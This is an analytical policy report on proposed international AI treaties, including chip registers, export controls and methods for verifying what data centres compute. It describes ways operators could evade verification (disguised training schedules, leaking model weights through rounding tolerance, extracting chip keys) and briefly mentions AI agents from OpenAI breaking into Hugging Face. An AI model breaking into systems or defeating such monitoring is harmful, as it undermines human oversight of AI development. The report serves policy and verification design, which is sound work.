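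The 2023 draft was much weaker on enforcement. Governments would have reported their own large concentrations of hardware and promised only to negotiate in good faith over inspections and an international agency. The treaty would have taken effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, even if neither country had an AI industry. It also defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers commonly train large models using numbers with fewer bits, so a company could have argued that most of its computation did not count. The November draft avoids this problem by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses.

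*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a treaty that would let companies build models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, which is behind the proposal, says the treaty would need to include both the United States and China and should ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

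This would preserve far more of AI's benefits than a ban, but it depends on tests that can show when to stop. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are immature. They cite the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that passing a test for a dangerous skill does not prove that a model is dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. The institutes would therefore often have to decide on ambiguous evidence, and the outcome would depend on who bore the burden of proof. The treaty might work much like a ban if developers had to show that a model was safe, while the institutes might rarely pause anything if they had to show that it was dangerous.

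Governments could also agree only to develop the means to slow automated AI research, as the employees' letter of July 2026 asked. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. At home, a consortium of government and industry would test monitoring technology and coordinate the construction of a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. These steps would not stop a training run, but governments would lose little by taking them if the feared acceleration never came. Without them, governments that later wanted a binding limit might be unable to verify compliance.

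Countries risk waiting too long to slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that if a slowdown comes late in a period of rapid progress, the country in second place can catch up with the leader at a high level of capability. The leader would then have more to lose by agreeing than if the slowdown had been spread over the whole period.

The least demanding option is a duty to notify other governments of serious incidents. Within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires early warning of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. An AI equivalent might have obliged the U.S. government to warn others when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Miotti's draft includes a hotline between national leaders. Scher and colleagues include secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs among the early steps toward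 their full agreement. Notification could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not limit what any country builds.

All five options in the table are proposals.

| Agreement | What it would forbid | Who must join | Verification needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research | The United States and China, then nearly every other country | Very extensive: chip tracking, inspectors on site, intelligence |
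| Global compute cap (Miotti) | Building, owning or using systems above the cap; human-level AI | Any two countries to start it; all leading AI countries for it to work | Extensive, but mostly left to later talks |
| Oversight treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Large runs without audits, or after an order to pause | The United States and China at least | Extensive: audits, and a way to find undeclared runs |
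| Agreement to build pacing tools (IFP) | Nothing at first | The United States and China; allies could begin alone | Little until governments set a limit |
| Incident notification | Keeping serious incidents secret | Any two countries, but most useful between the leaders | Little; mostly trust and intelligence |

### What the drafts borrow from arms control

The NPT is the main model for the MIRI draft. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, and in return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. In the draft, chips take the place of reactors, and a country may have them if it lets inspectors check what they are used for. The draft also follows the NPT in providing for regular review conferences and leaving technical detail to separate documents.

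The NPT, however, lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the MIRI draft would ban superintelligence for everyone. In that respect the draft is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans a whole class of weapon. Scher and colleagues took their challenge inspections, their procedure for answering accusations and much of their withdrawal clause from the CWC, but they made the inspections easier to stop. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it, whereas under the MIRI draft either of two members can stop it.

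They also cite a protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people, because governments agreed to it before such weapons had spread. They caution that a precedent shows governments have been willing to accept a mechanism, but not that it would work for AI.

AI models may be harder to control than nuclear material because people can copy software. A country that wants a nuclear weapon must obtain its own uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can weigh what it has. The weights of DeepSeek-V3, at one byte for each of its 671 billion parameters, would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to run the model, and the MIRI draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. Inspectors would have little left to count once a dangerous model had leaked, so MIRI concentrates on preventing anyone from training one.

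AI's civilian uses also complicate a treaty. Nuclear and chemical inspectors deal with civilian industries too, but they can often learn much from the material itself, such as how far someone has enriched uranium. AI chips are harder to judge this way because the same chips can run a translation service and, hours later, a forbidden training run. Limits on AI would also cost the economy more than limits on nerve gas did. In this respect, Finke compares an AI agreement to environmental treaties, in which countries give up immediate economic gains to avoid a shared danger.

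Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can cover private industry. The main American chemical trade association supported it, but chemical companies did not depend on selling weapons. A cap on training would restrict the product that the leading AI companies depend on for their future, so they would have much more reason to lobby against it.

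The draft treaties would also need to work better than the treaties they are modeled on. The NPT has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Most people regard that as a partial success. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard an agreement with the NPT's record would be a failure.

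### How the United States could join

The Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present consent. With all 100 present, 34 can block it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, more than four years after the United States had signed it. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against.

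The president could instead conclude an executive agreement, which binds the United States under international law without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Sometimes both houses of Congress approve such an agreement by ordinary majorities, as they did in 1972 for an interim limit on Soviet and American missiles. Winning that approval is only somewhat easier than winning a two-thirds vote, because opponents in the Senate can usually require 60 votes to end debate.

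A president can also make some agreements alone, but only within powers the Constitution or Congress has already granted. Under a federal arms control statute, only a treaty or an act of Congress may oblige the United States to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. It is an open question whether a cap on AI training would count as a limit on armaments.

A political commitment needs no vote because it creates no legal obligation, but it can still be detailed. The U.S. government regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, yet the deal set numerical limits and provided for inspections. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. This form would suit incident notification or joint work on verification, where a government loses little if the other side stops cooperating. It would be a poor fit for the MIRI draft, because no country is likely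 to give up a lead in AI for a promise that the next president could drop.

That draft's wording leaves its legal form somewhat open. The book's version was called a treaty and used "shall not" to prohibit its parties from developing superintelligence. The November version is called an "agreement" and mostly uses the present tense to describe what each party does. Lawyers often avoid "shall" when they want a text to be non-binding, but the provisions on entry into force and withdrawal make sense only if the agreement is meant to be binding.

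Whichever route the president chose, a ban on large training runs would almost certainly also need a statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is not enforceable as domestic law unless Congress implements it or the treaty was meant to take effect by itself. American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime without an act of Congress. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a separate act in 1998 to apply it to people and companies. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

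The United States might break the agreement almost at once unless Congress passed the implementing statute before ratification. Congress took about 18 months after the Senate's vote to pass the chemical weapons act, while the MIRI draft allows 120 days to bring all large clusters under monitoring. The statute would also need careful drafting. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the chemical weapons act to a woman who had tried to poison her husband's lover, because it doubted that Congress had meant such broad words to cover a local crime. Scher and colleagues note that the Constitution would require the government to compensate owners if it seized their chips rather than just monitoring them.

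A statute that bans training might outlast the treaty. Presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without asking the Senate, as happened in 2019 with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The statute would remain in force until Congress repealed it, unless Congress had tied it to the treaty. American companies could then be bound by a limit that no longer applied to their foreign rivals.

### Objections and the drafters' replies

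Many people would object first to the lost benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues reply that hospitals and businesses could keep using today's models and that work on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue. The size of the loss would depend largely on how long the halt lasted. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they would rather prepare for decades and end the halt early if possible. Ending it early would be harder than that suggests, because the voting rules let either the United States or China refuse to relax the limits. One might refuse because it expected the other to gain more, and the halt might continue after the original reason for it had gone.

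Some critics would use AI to solve the alignment problem or defend against dangerous AI instead of accepting a long halt. The drafters answer that early systems may not be capable or trustworthy enough for alignment research, and that attackers may exploit some technologies before anyone can build a defence. Neither side has much evidence on whether defence has the advantage. The Existential Risk Observatory notes that many alignment projects rely on it, but that few people have studied the question.

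The agreement would also concentrate power. Governments would know where nearly all the large chip clusters were, monitor what they did and keep track of leading researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. They suggest safeguards such as narrowly defined powers and public reporting. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and controllable. If it is distant, governments would acquire surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened. Scher and colleagues also say little about the power that Washington and Beijing would gain over everyone else, which the book's fifteen-member council would have limited.

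A treaty could also reward cheating, because a government that restrains its own companies may hand the lead to a rival that only pretends to do the same. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory, since a race to superintelligence would end badly for the winner too. That prospect would deter a government that shared their view of the danger, but not one that expected to control what it built. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that are both better off at a slower pace, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret.

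According to the paper, detection must come early enough for the other government to restart its own development and recover its position. Finke's figure for the American lead gives a rough idea of how early that is. If American companies stopped completely and a hidden Chinese project continued at the ordinary pace, the project would catch up in about seven months. A hidden project would probably have fewer chips and move more slowly, which would give inspectors longer to find it.

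## Locating and counting AI chips

A hidden AI project would need thousands of chips, which its government would have to buy, make or hold back from inspectors. If inspectors knew how many chips existed and where they all were, they could rule out a large secret training run without searching for it. Nobody has such a count today, but Epoch AI has started one using public sources. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total.

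### Why enforcement starts with chips

Few firms can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors at their core. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that kind of memory on a large scale. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues think that two or three plants probably make most of the world's AI processors. But China's own supply chain is growing, and outsiders could count its output only with China's consent.

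Large groups of chips are also easy to spot. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a data centre with 10,000 of them needs around 10 megawatts (MW) once cooling is included. Its cooling equipment and electrical connections are visible in satellite images. Smaller data centres look much more like ordinary commercial buildings.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) advises governments to track chips rather than data centres. About 500 data centres already have a capacity of more than 10 MW, and many of them do not train AI. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after three years the same computation would need only a quarter of the power. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips.

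### From the factory to the data centre

Inspectors could count AI chips the way they account for nuclear material, by comparing what enters each stage of production with what leaves it. The MIRI draft would start at fabrication, where TSMC would report how many processors it made and the memory firms would report their output. Each model of AI chip uses a fixed amount of memory, so a packaging plant that received enough memory for 100,000 chips but reported making only 80,000 would have to explain the difference.

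Sales records would show who bought the finished chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of these records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, to find chips sold before the agreement. They expect that even a secret government programme will have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. The records are less useful if a buyer has resold the chips or is a shell company.

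Governments would have to give the treaty's technical body 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within one country, and inspectors could watch the move. On arrival, the government would record the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they were connected, in a national register. Each government would update its register at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body certified that they had been destroyed, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

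The simplest way to check a register is to visit the building. Inspectors could count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras, and MIRI notes that such inspections could start almost immediately with current technology. Seals would show whether anyone had opened a rack or storeroom between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Inspectors could also check what leaves the building. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to weigh, and in some cases X-ray, large vehicles leaving former missile factories.

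A location check could make some of these visits unnecessary. A server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area. An operator can delay a reply but can't speed up the signal, so the method can show that a chip is near a server but not where a missing chip has gone.

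The check works only if the key stays inside the chip. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from a current chip and use another device to answer from the approved location. Chips already in use would also need a software update, which their owners could refuse to install. Location checks are therefore more likely to catch a smuggler than a government determined to cheat.

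*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that records of who has held each chip could still work if a developer split its training among many small clusters, which gives them an advantage over any search for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect chip tracking to remain feasible as compute thresholds fall, although a thief would then need to divert fewer chips for the theft to matter.

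### The 16-chip rule

The MIRI draft would cover any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips would belong to the same set if they were in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceeded 25 gigabits a second, or if they worked together on a task. A laboratory could keep two standard servers with eight H100s each without monitoring, but adding a third in the same building would bring all 24 chips under monitoring. A single GB200 NVL72, one of Nvidia's newer rack-sized servers, would exceed the limit. Ten H200s would also exceed it because they have more memory than 16 H100s, although their rated speed only equals that of ten H100s.

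Nobody has published a count of the sites this rule would cover. The closest substitute is Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate of the number of data centres at different power levels. The table shows this estimate alongside the draft's timetable for registering clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Data centres worldwide with at least that much power | When the draft expects clusters of this size to be registered |
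|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | No estimate | Year 2 |

These figures include data centres without any AI chips, so they overstate the number of sites to inspect. But they leave out offices and university departments that keep a few servers, and the 16-chip rule would cover some of these sites. Inspecting the sites above 10 MW looks manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Inspecting tens of thousands of smaller sites would require a much larger inspectorate than any that exists.

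Scher and colleagues would consolidate chips into fewer sites. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, while those below 1,000 would move into larger monitored buildings. Their owners would then use the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors might need to be able to reach every site from an international airport within 12 hours.

The timetable allows up to two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which conflicts with the draft's own 120-day deadline. Many governments could therefore be in technical breach soon after joining. The practical risk would be smaller than this suggests, because most chips are in a few large clusters that inspectors would reach first, and a single cluster of 16 chips would need years to complete a forbidden training run.

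The draft doesn't require governments to register every chip, but they would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice anyone assembling a new cluster. Scher and colleagues expect few chips to be unaccounted for once the clusters are registered. That may be optimistic in countries where chips have been smuggled in.

### Chips that nobody counted

No government runs a system like this. The closest existing measure is U.S. export controls, which require a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the most advanced AI chips to China. They apply even to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because its factories use American technology. The controls are meant to keep chips away from a rival, so China has little reason to help enforce them. American officials have no right to inspect Chinese data centres and depend heavily on sellers to find out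 who their customers are.

Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the total was likely between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, but did not explain how they got those numbers. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated from incomplete evidence that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates cover different periods, and the top of each range is at least ten times the bottom.

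Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips, so 100,000 is about 0.5% of the total and 1 million is about 5%. Even 100,000 would matter to a treaty, because that many H100s in one place could exceed the MIRI draft's upper training limit within hours.

Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips worldwide might remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search of the records. Some of these probably belong to small companies that attract little attention, so not all of them are smuggled. If all of them were as fast as an H100, they could form ten clusters of 100,000 chips or nearly 60,000 clusters just above the 16-chip limit. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding the ten large clusters but very little chance of finding all the small ones.

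### What officials knew about

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to a Bloomberg review of trade records cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. That would buy nearly 150,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price, though some of the money presumably went to other equipment. U.S. authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it by the time the United States blacklisted it in November 2026.

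The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after it spotted suspicious activity, Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reported. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list. But the department took until November 23, 2026 to add Megaspeed to its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. It added six other companies the same day, including a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denied that the unit had ever diverted restricted chips.

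Part of the delay may have been justified, because a criminal investigation takes time and prosecutors may not want to alert a suspect. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months.

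The listing came only after weeks of publicity about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom U.S. officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. Commerce had not added any company to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). This suggests a wider reluctance to list companies, not just difficulty with this case.

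Experts also disagree about what the listing achieved. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that it would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because Commerce had left out a designation that extends the restriction to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that officials will now reject any licence application from Megaspeed by default. Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company more than a year earlier.

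The government also approved large sales. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026. That is close to the top of Scher and colleagues' range for smuggling. Tencent could buy 150,000 of the chips and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies.

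By May, neither manufacturer had delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. Better tracking would not have changed the approvals, since officials already knew the proposed buyers and quantities. The administration had chosen to allow some sales, although critics see the approvals as a failure of the controls.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also use restricted chips without importing any. As the United States tightened its controls, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of advanced chips and rented computing time to Chinese customers. NextShark reports that Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to Alibaba. Checking the location of a chip in Malaysia would not have revealed that its user was in China.

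BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. It reversed this in an interim rule released on November 16, 2026, which took effect three days later. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." An H100 has 15,824 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s.

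The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A data centre operator may need a licence if it starts renting enough capacity to a Chinese company, and those already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and resolve any doubts before shipping. Services that only recommend products or videos can qualify for an exemption.

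The BIS limit is about 47 times higher than the MIRI draft's. Scher and colleagues assume that developers would run the chips in a fast, less precise number format, and at that speed 758 H100s could reach the draft's upper training limit in about 15 days. BIS counts capacity across data centres that share work, but a customer might rent smaller amounts from several operators unaware of one another. These gaps don't make the rule badly designed for its purpose, which is to deny Chinese companies a large advantage, but a limit meant to prevent a single forbidden training run would have to be much lower.

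Another part of the rule resembles a partial chip register. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the transactions appear in monthly reports that list the product, quantity, performance, destination and parties. BIS will learn where many chips were supposed to go, but it will still need inspections or location checks to find out whether they stayed there.

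The new rule on remote access may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. BIS now says a 2023 rule already prohibited remote rentals of the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS's announcement said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to issue the new rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

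### The chip bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. This would help officials detect chip movements that they now often learn about only after someone investigates the buyer. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But around the time of a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can report where its processors are.

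As introduced in the House, the AI OVERWATCH Act would have required Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, so that Congress could pass a resolution to block them. The later version would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, but Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that it would last at least 18 months. H200s are a generation older than Blackwell, so the ban would not by itself cancel the approvals that Commerce gave in 2026.

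By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to put both bills into the annual defence bill, according to people who spoke to Eastland anonymously. They had also agreed to include the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on the equipment China needs to make its own chips. The final text was not yet public and Congress had not passed it, but the measures had a good chance of becoming law because the defence bill has done so every year for decades. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied successfully to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill.

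### What a cooperative treaty would change

A treaty would give China a reason to help count its chips. Chinese authorities can demand reports from every owner, search warehouses and question the technicians who build data centres, none of which American officials can do there. Inspectors could compare China's chip register with Nvidia's sales records. They could also count chips made by Huawei and other Chinese firms, which U.S. export controls do little to track. American data centres would be open to the same checks.

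A treaty would also reduce demand for smuggled chips. Under the MIRI draft, sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved if the chips went into monitored facilities. A Chinese company that only wanted to run existing models would then have little reason to pay a smuggler. Owners of chips that had already been smuggled in might still be afraid to declare them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could offer to buy these chips or compensate owners who hand them over for monitoring. The United States would probably also have to promise not to prosecute the owners.

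Scher and colleagues defend the search for old chips against critics who question its value because new chips will soon outnumber them. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. If a million unmonitored chips could support a forbidden project, producing 20 million monitored ones would not weaken it. Monitoring new production would, however, stop the unmonitored stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. AI chips usually have a working life of a few years, so any that inspectors missed would gradually wear out or become outdated. Every year without production monitoring makes that initial search larger.

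Even with cooperation, a government could cheat by leaving chips off its register or telling its police not to search thoroughly. A location check would be weak evidence of where chips are if the government could extract the keys from them. The United States and China would therefore still need their own intelligence about each other.

A treaty might make it somewhat harder to ignore a known violation. In the Megaspeed case, the U.S. government both investigated the company and decided when to act, and foreign governments had no formal way to press it. Under a treaty, the United States and China could each complain if the other protected one of its own companies. But because the MIRI draft includes an inspection veto, the complaining country might know roughly where the chips were and still be unable to count them.

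## Checking what declared data centres are doing

A declared data centre is one that its government has reported under an agreement, so inspectors already know roughly how many chips it holds. They still have to find out whether those chips are training a forbidden model or only running permitted ones, without seeing the model's weights, the company's code or, at a military site, the questions officers ask the model.

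Inference means running a finished model. In a large training run, thousands of chips share their adjustments to the weights and usually work in step, which produces a recognisable pattern of power use and network traffic. Post-training is harder to recognise because the chips are doing inference while the model attempts problems.

### Activity logs and repeated work

The most direct method is for the operator to log what each chip did and when, and for inspectors to add up the hours. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run.

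Larger sites need more accurate accounts. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the practical speed given earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or just under 1% of that total. Accounts with a 5% margin of error could not reveal such a run. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same run would take nearly 10% of the month's chip-hours, and inspectors would almost certainly notice it.

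An operator could falsify its logs, so inspectors would have some of the logged work repeated. The operator supplies the model, code and data for a chosen segment, a trusted computer runs it again, and inspectors learn whether the results match. For a declared training run, the computer could start from one saved copy of the weights and check whether training reproduces the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an operator might be able to fabricate results that pass this check without having done the work, and that researchers still need better tests for such forgeries.

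Honestly declared work may also fail to match exactly when it is rerun, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. If inspectors tolerate small differences, an operator can use that tolerance to hide information in a model's output. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips could, in the worst case, leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is software that makes inference exactly repeatable. DeepSeek released such software for a production model in April 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed.

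### Limiting and recording network traffic

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow connections to everything else. The slow connections would be fast enough for the text that customers send and receive, but too slow for the weight adjustments that groups of chips would have to share in a larger training run.

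Training a model requires sending far more data than running one does. If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes 200 bytes to send, the group needs to send about 51 megabytes a second. One set of training adjustments for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at that speed would take more than an hour, whereas an ordinary training run shares a new set every second or so.

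However, researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication, and better methods could make a fixed limit ineffective. A single group of 128 H100s could also train a model by itself, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so inspectors would still have to check each group every few months.

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording traffic instead of restricting it. Their device would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and compute hashes of the data passing through. A hash is a short string that changes if the data is altered but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator could confirm this because a split in the optical fibre would give it a copy of everything sent to them. The operator would keep the data itself. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any hash, and the operator could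 not substitute other data because the hash would not match.

This device would make it hard to get a model out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop anyone from training one inside. It would therefore help less if the owner were content to use the model there. Devices on the cables between the chips would cover internal work too, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that tapping all of this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

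### Measuring power

Inspectors can measure power inside the chip, on the cable that feeds it, or where electricity enters the building. Measuring closer to the chip gives more detail but requires either many more devices or more trust in the operator.

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and other readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier trained on once-a-second readings from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds missing from its training data. The readings are easy to share because they contain no weights or training data. But data centre operators control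 the software that reports the readings, so they could send false ones unless the hardware prevented it.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping an external probe around the power cable of a single H200. From five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, they distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. Training was distinguishable mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the weights.

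Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four disguises, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. They tested each disguise against a detector trained on only the other three. Three of the disguises were caught at least 99% of the time, but the fourth was caught in only 48% to 88% of recordings, depending on the model. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%, but they designed the rule after seeing the disguise, and an operator could invent another disguise.

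Metering power at the building's supply would take far fewer devices. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated data. During training, power rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. Their method tracks this rhythm even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. With at least two meter readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, and it gave a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods that contained no such run. At that rate, one data centre would produce nearly three false alarms a day. They therefore combined a full day of readings into a stricter test, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. Even so, inspectors who ran that test daily at 500 data centres would get a false alarm about every other day.

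Of the eight simulated disguises, only an extremely irregular training schedule worked well. Its strongest version escaped detection in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87% of these runs. In small experiments on a real chip, training a model to the same standard on this schedule took 93% more compute. A government might accept the extra compute for a model it thought decisive, but the run would take almost twice as long, giving inspectors more time to find it.

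These results need confirmation in a real data centre. The method detects a rhythm, so other machinery or software with a similar cycle would also trigger it. The simulation also treated small training and fine-tuning jobs as normal background, so the method is suited to finding one dominant run and might miss the post-training that the MIRI draft would also limit.

### Signed statements from the chip

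Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about the software it has run. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software. That software would record the code, data and model used in each job and sign a certificate with a secret key stored in the chip. Inspectors could then confirm that a particular model produced a particular output without seeing either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes this as potentially the most precise method, because inspectors would not have to infer the chip's activity from outside.

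A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined secret data and learn only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on private computing, to run confidential safety tests.

These features are hard to secure because the inspected government holds the chip and may be among the world's best hackers. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in such features in 2024, across its own products and AMD's. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

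### One inspection, from log to verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, combines several of these methods into one procedure. Suppose the procedure applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s whose operator declares that it ran only inference for 30 days.

Before the month begins, both sides check the cabling and the devices that record traffic. Guards, cameras and sensors then monitor who enters, what equipment they touch, and whether the servers are emitting radio or sound signals. During the month, the traffic-recording devices send hashes to the inspectors while the operator stores the data. The operator also supplies a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.

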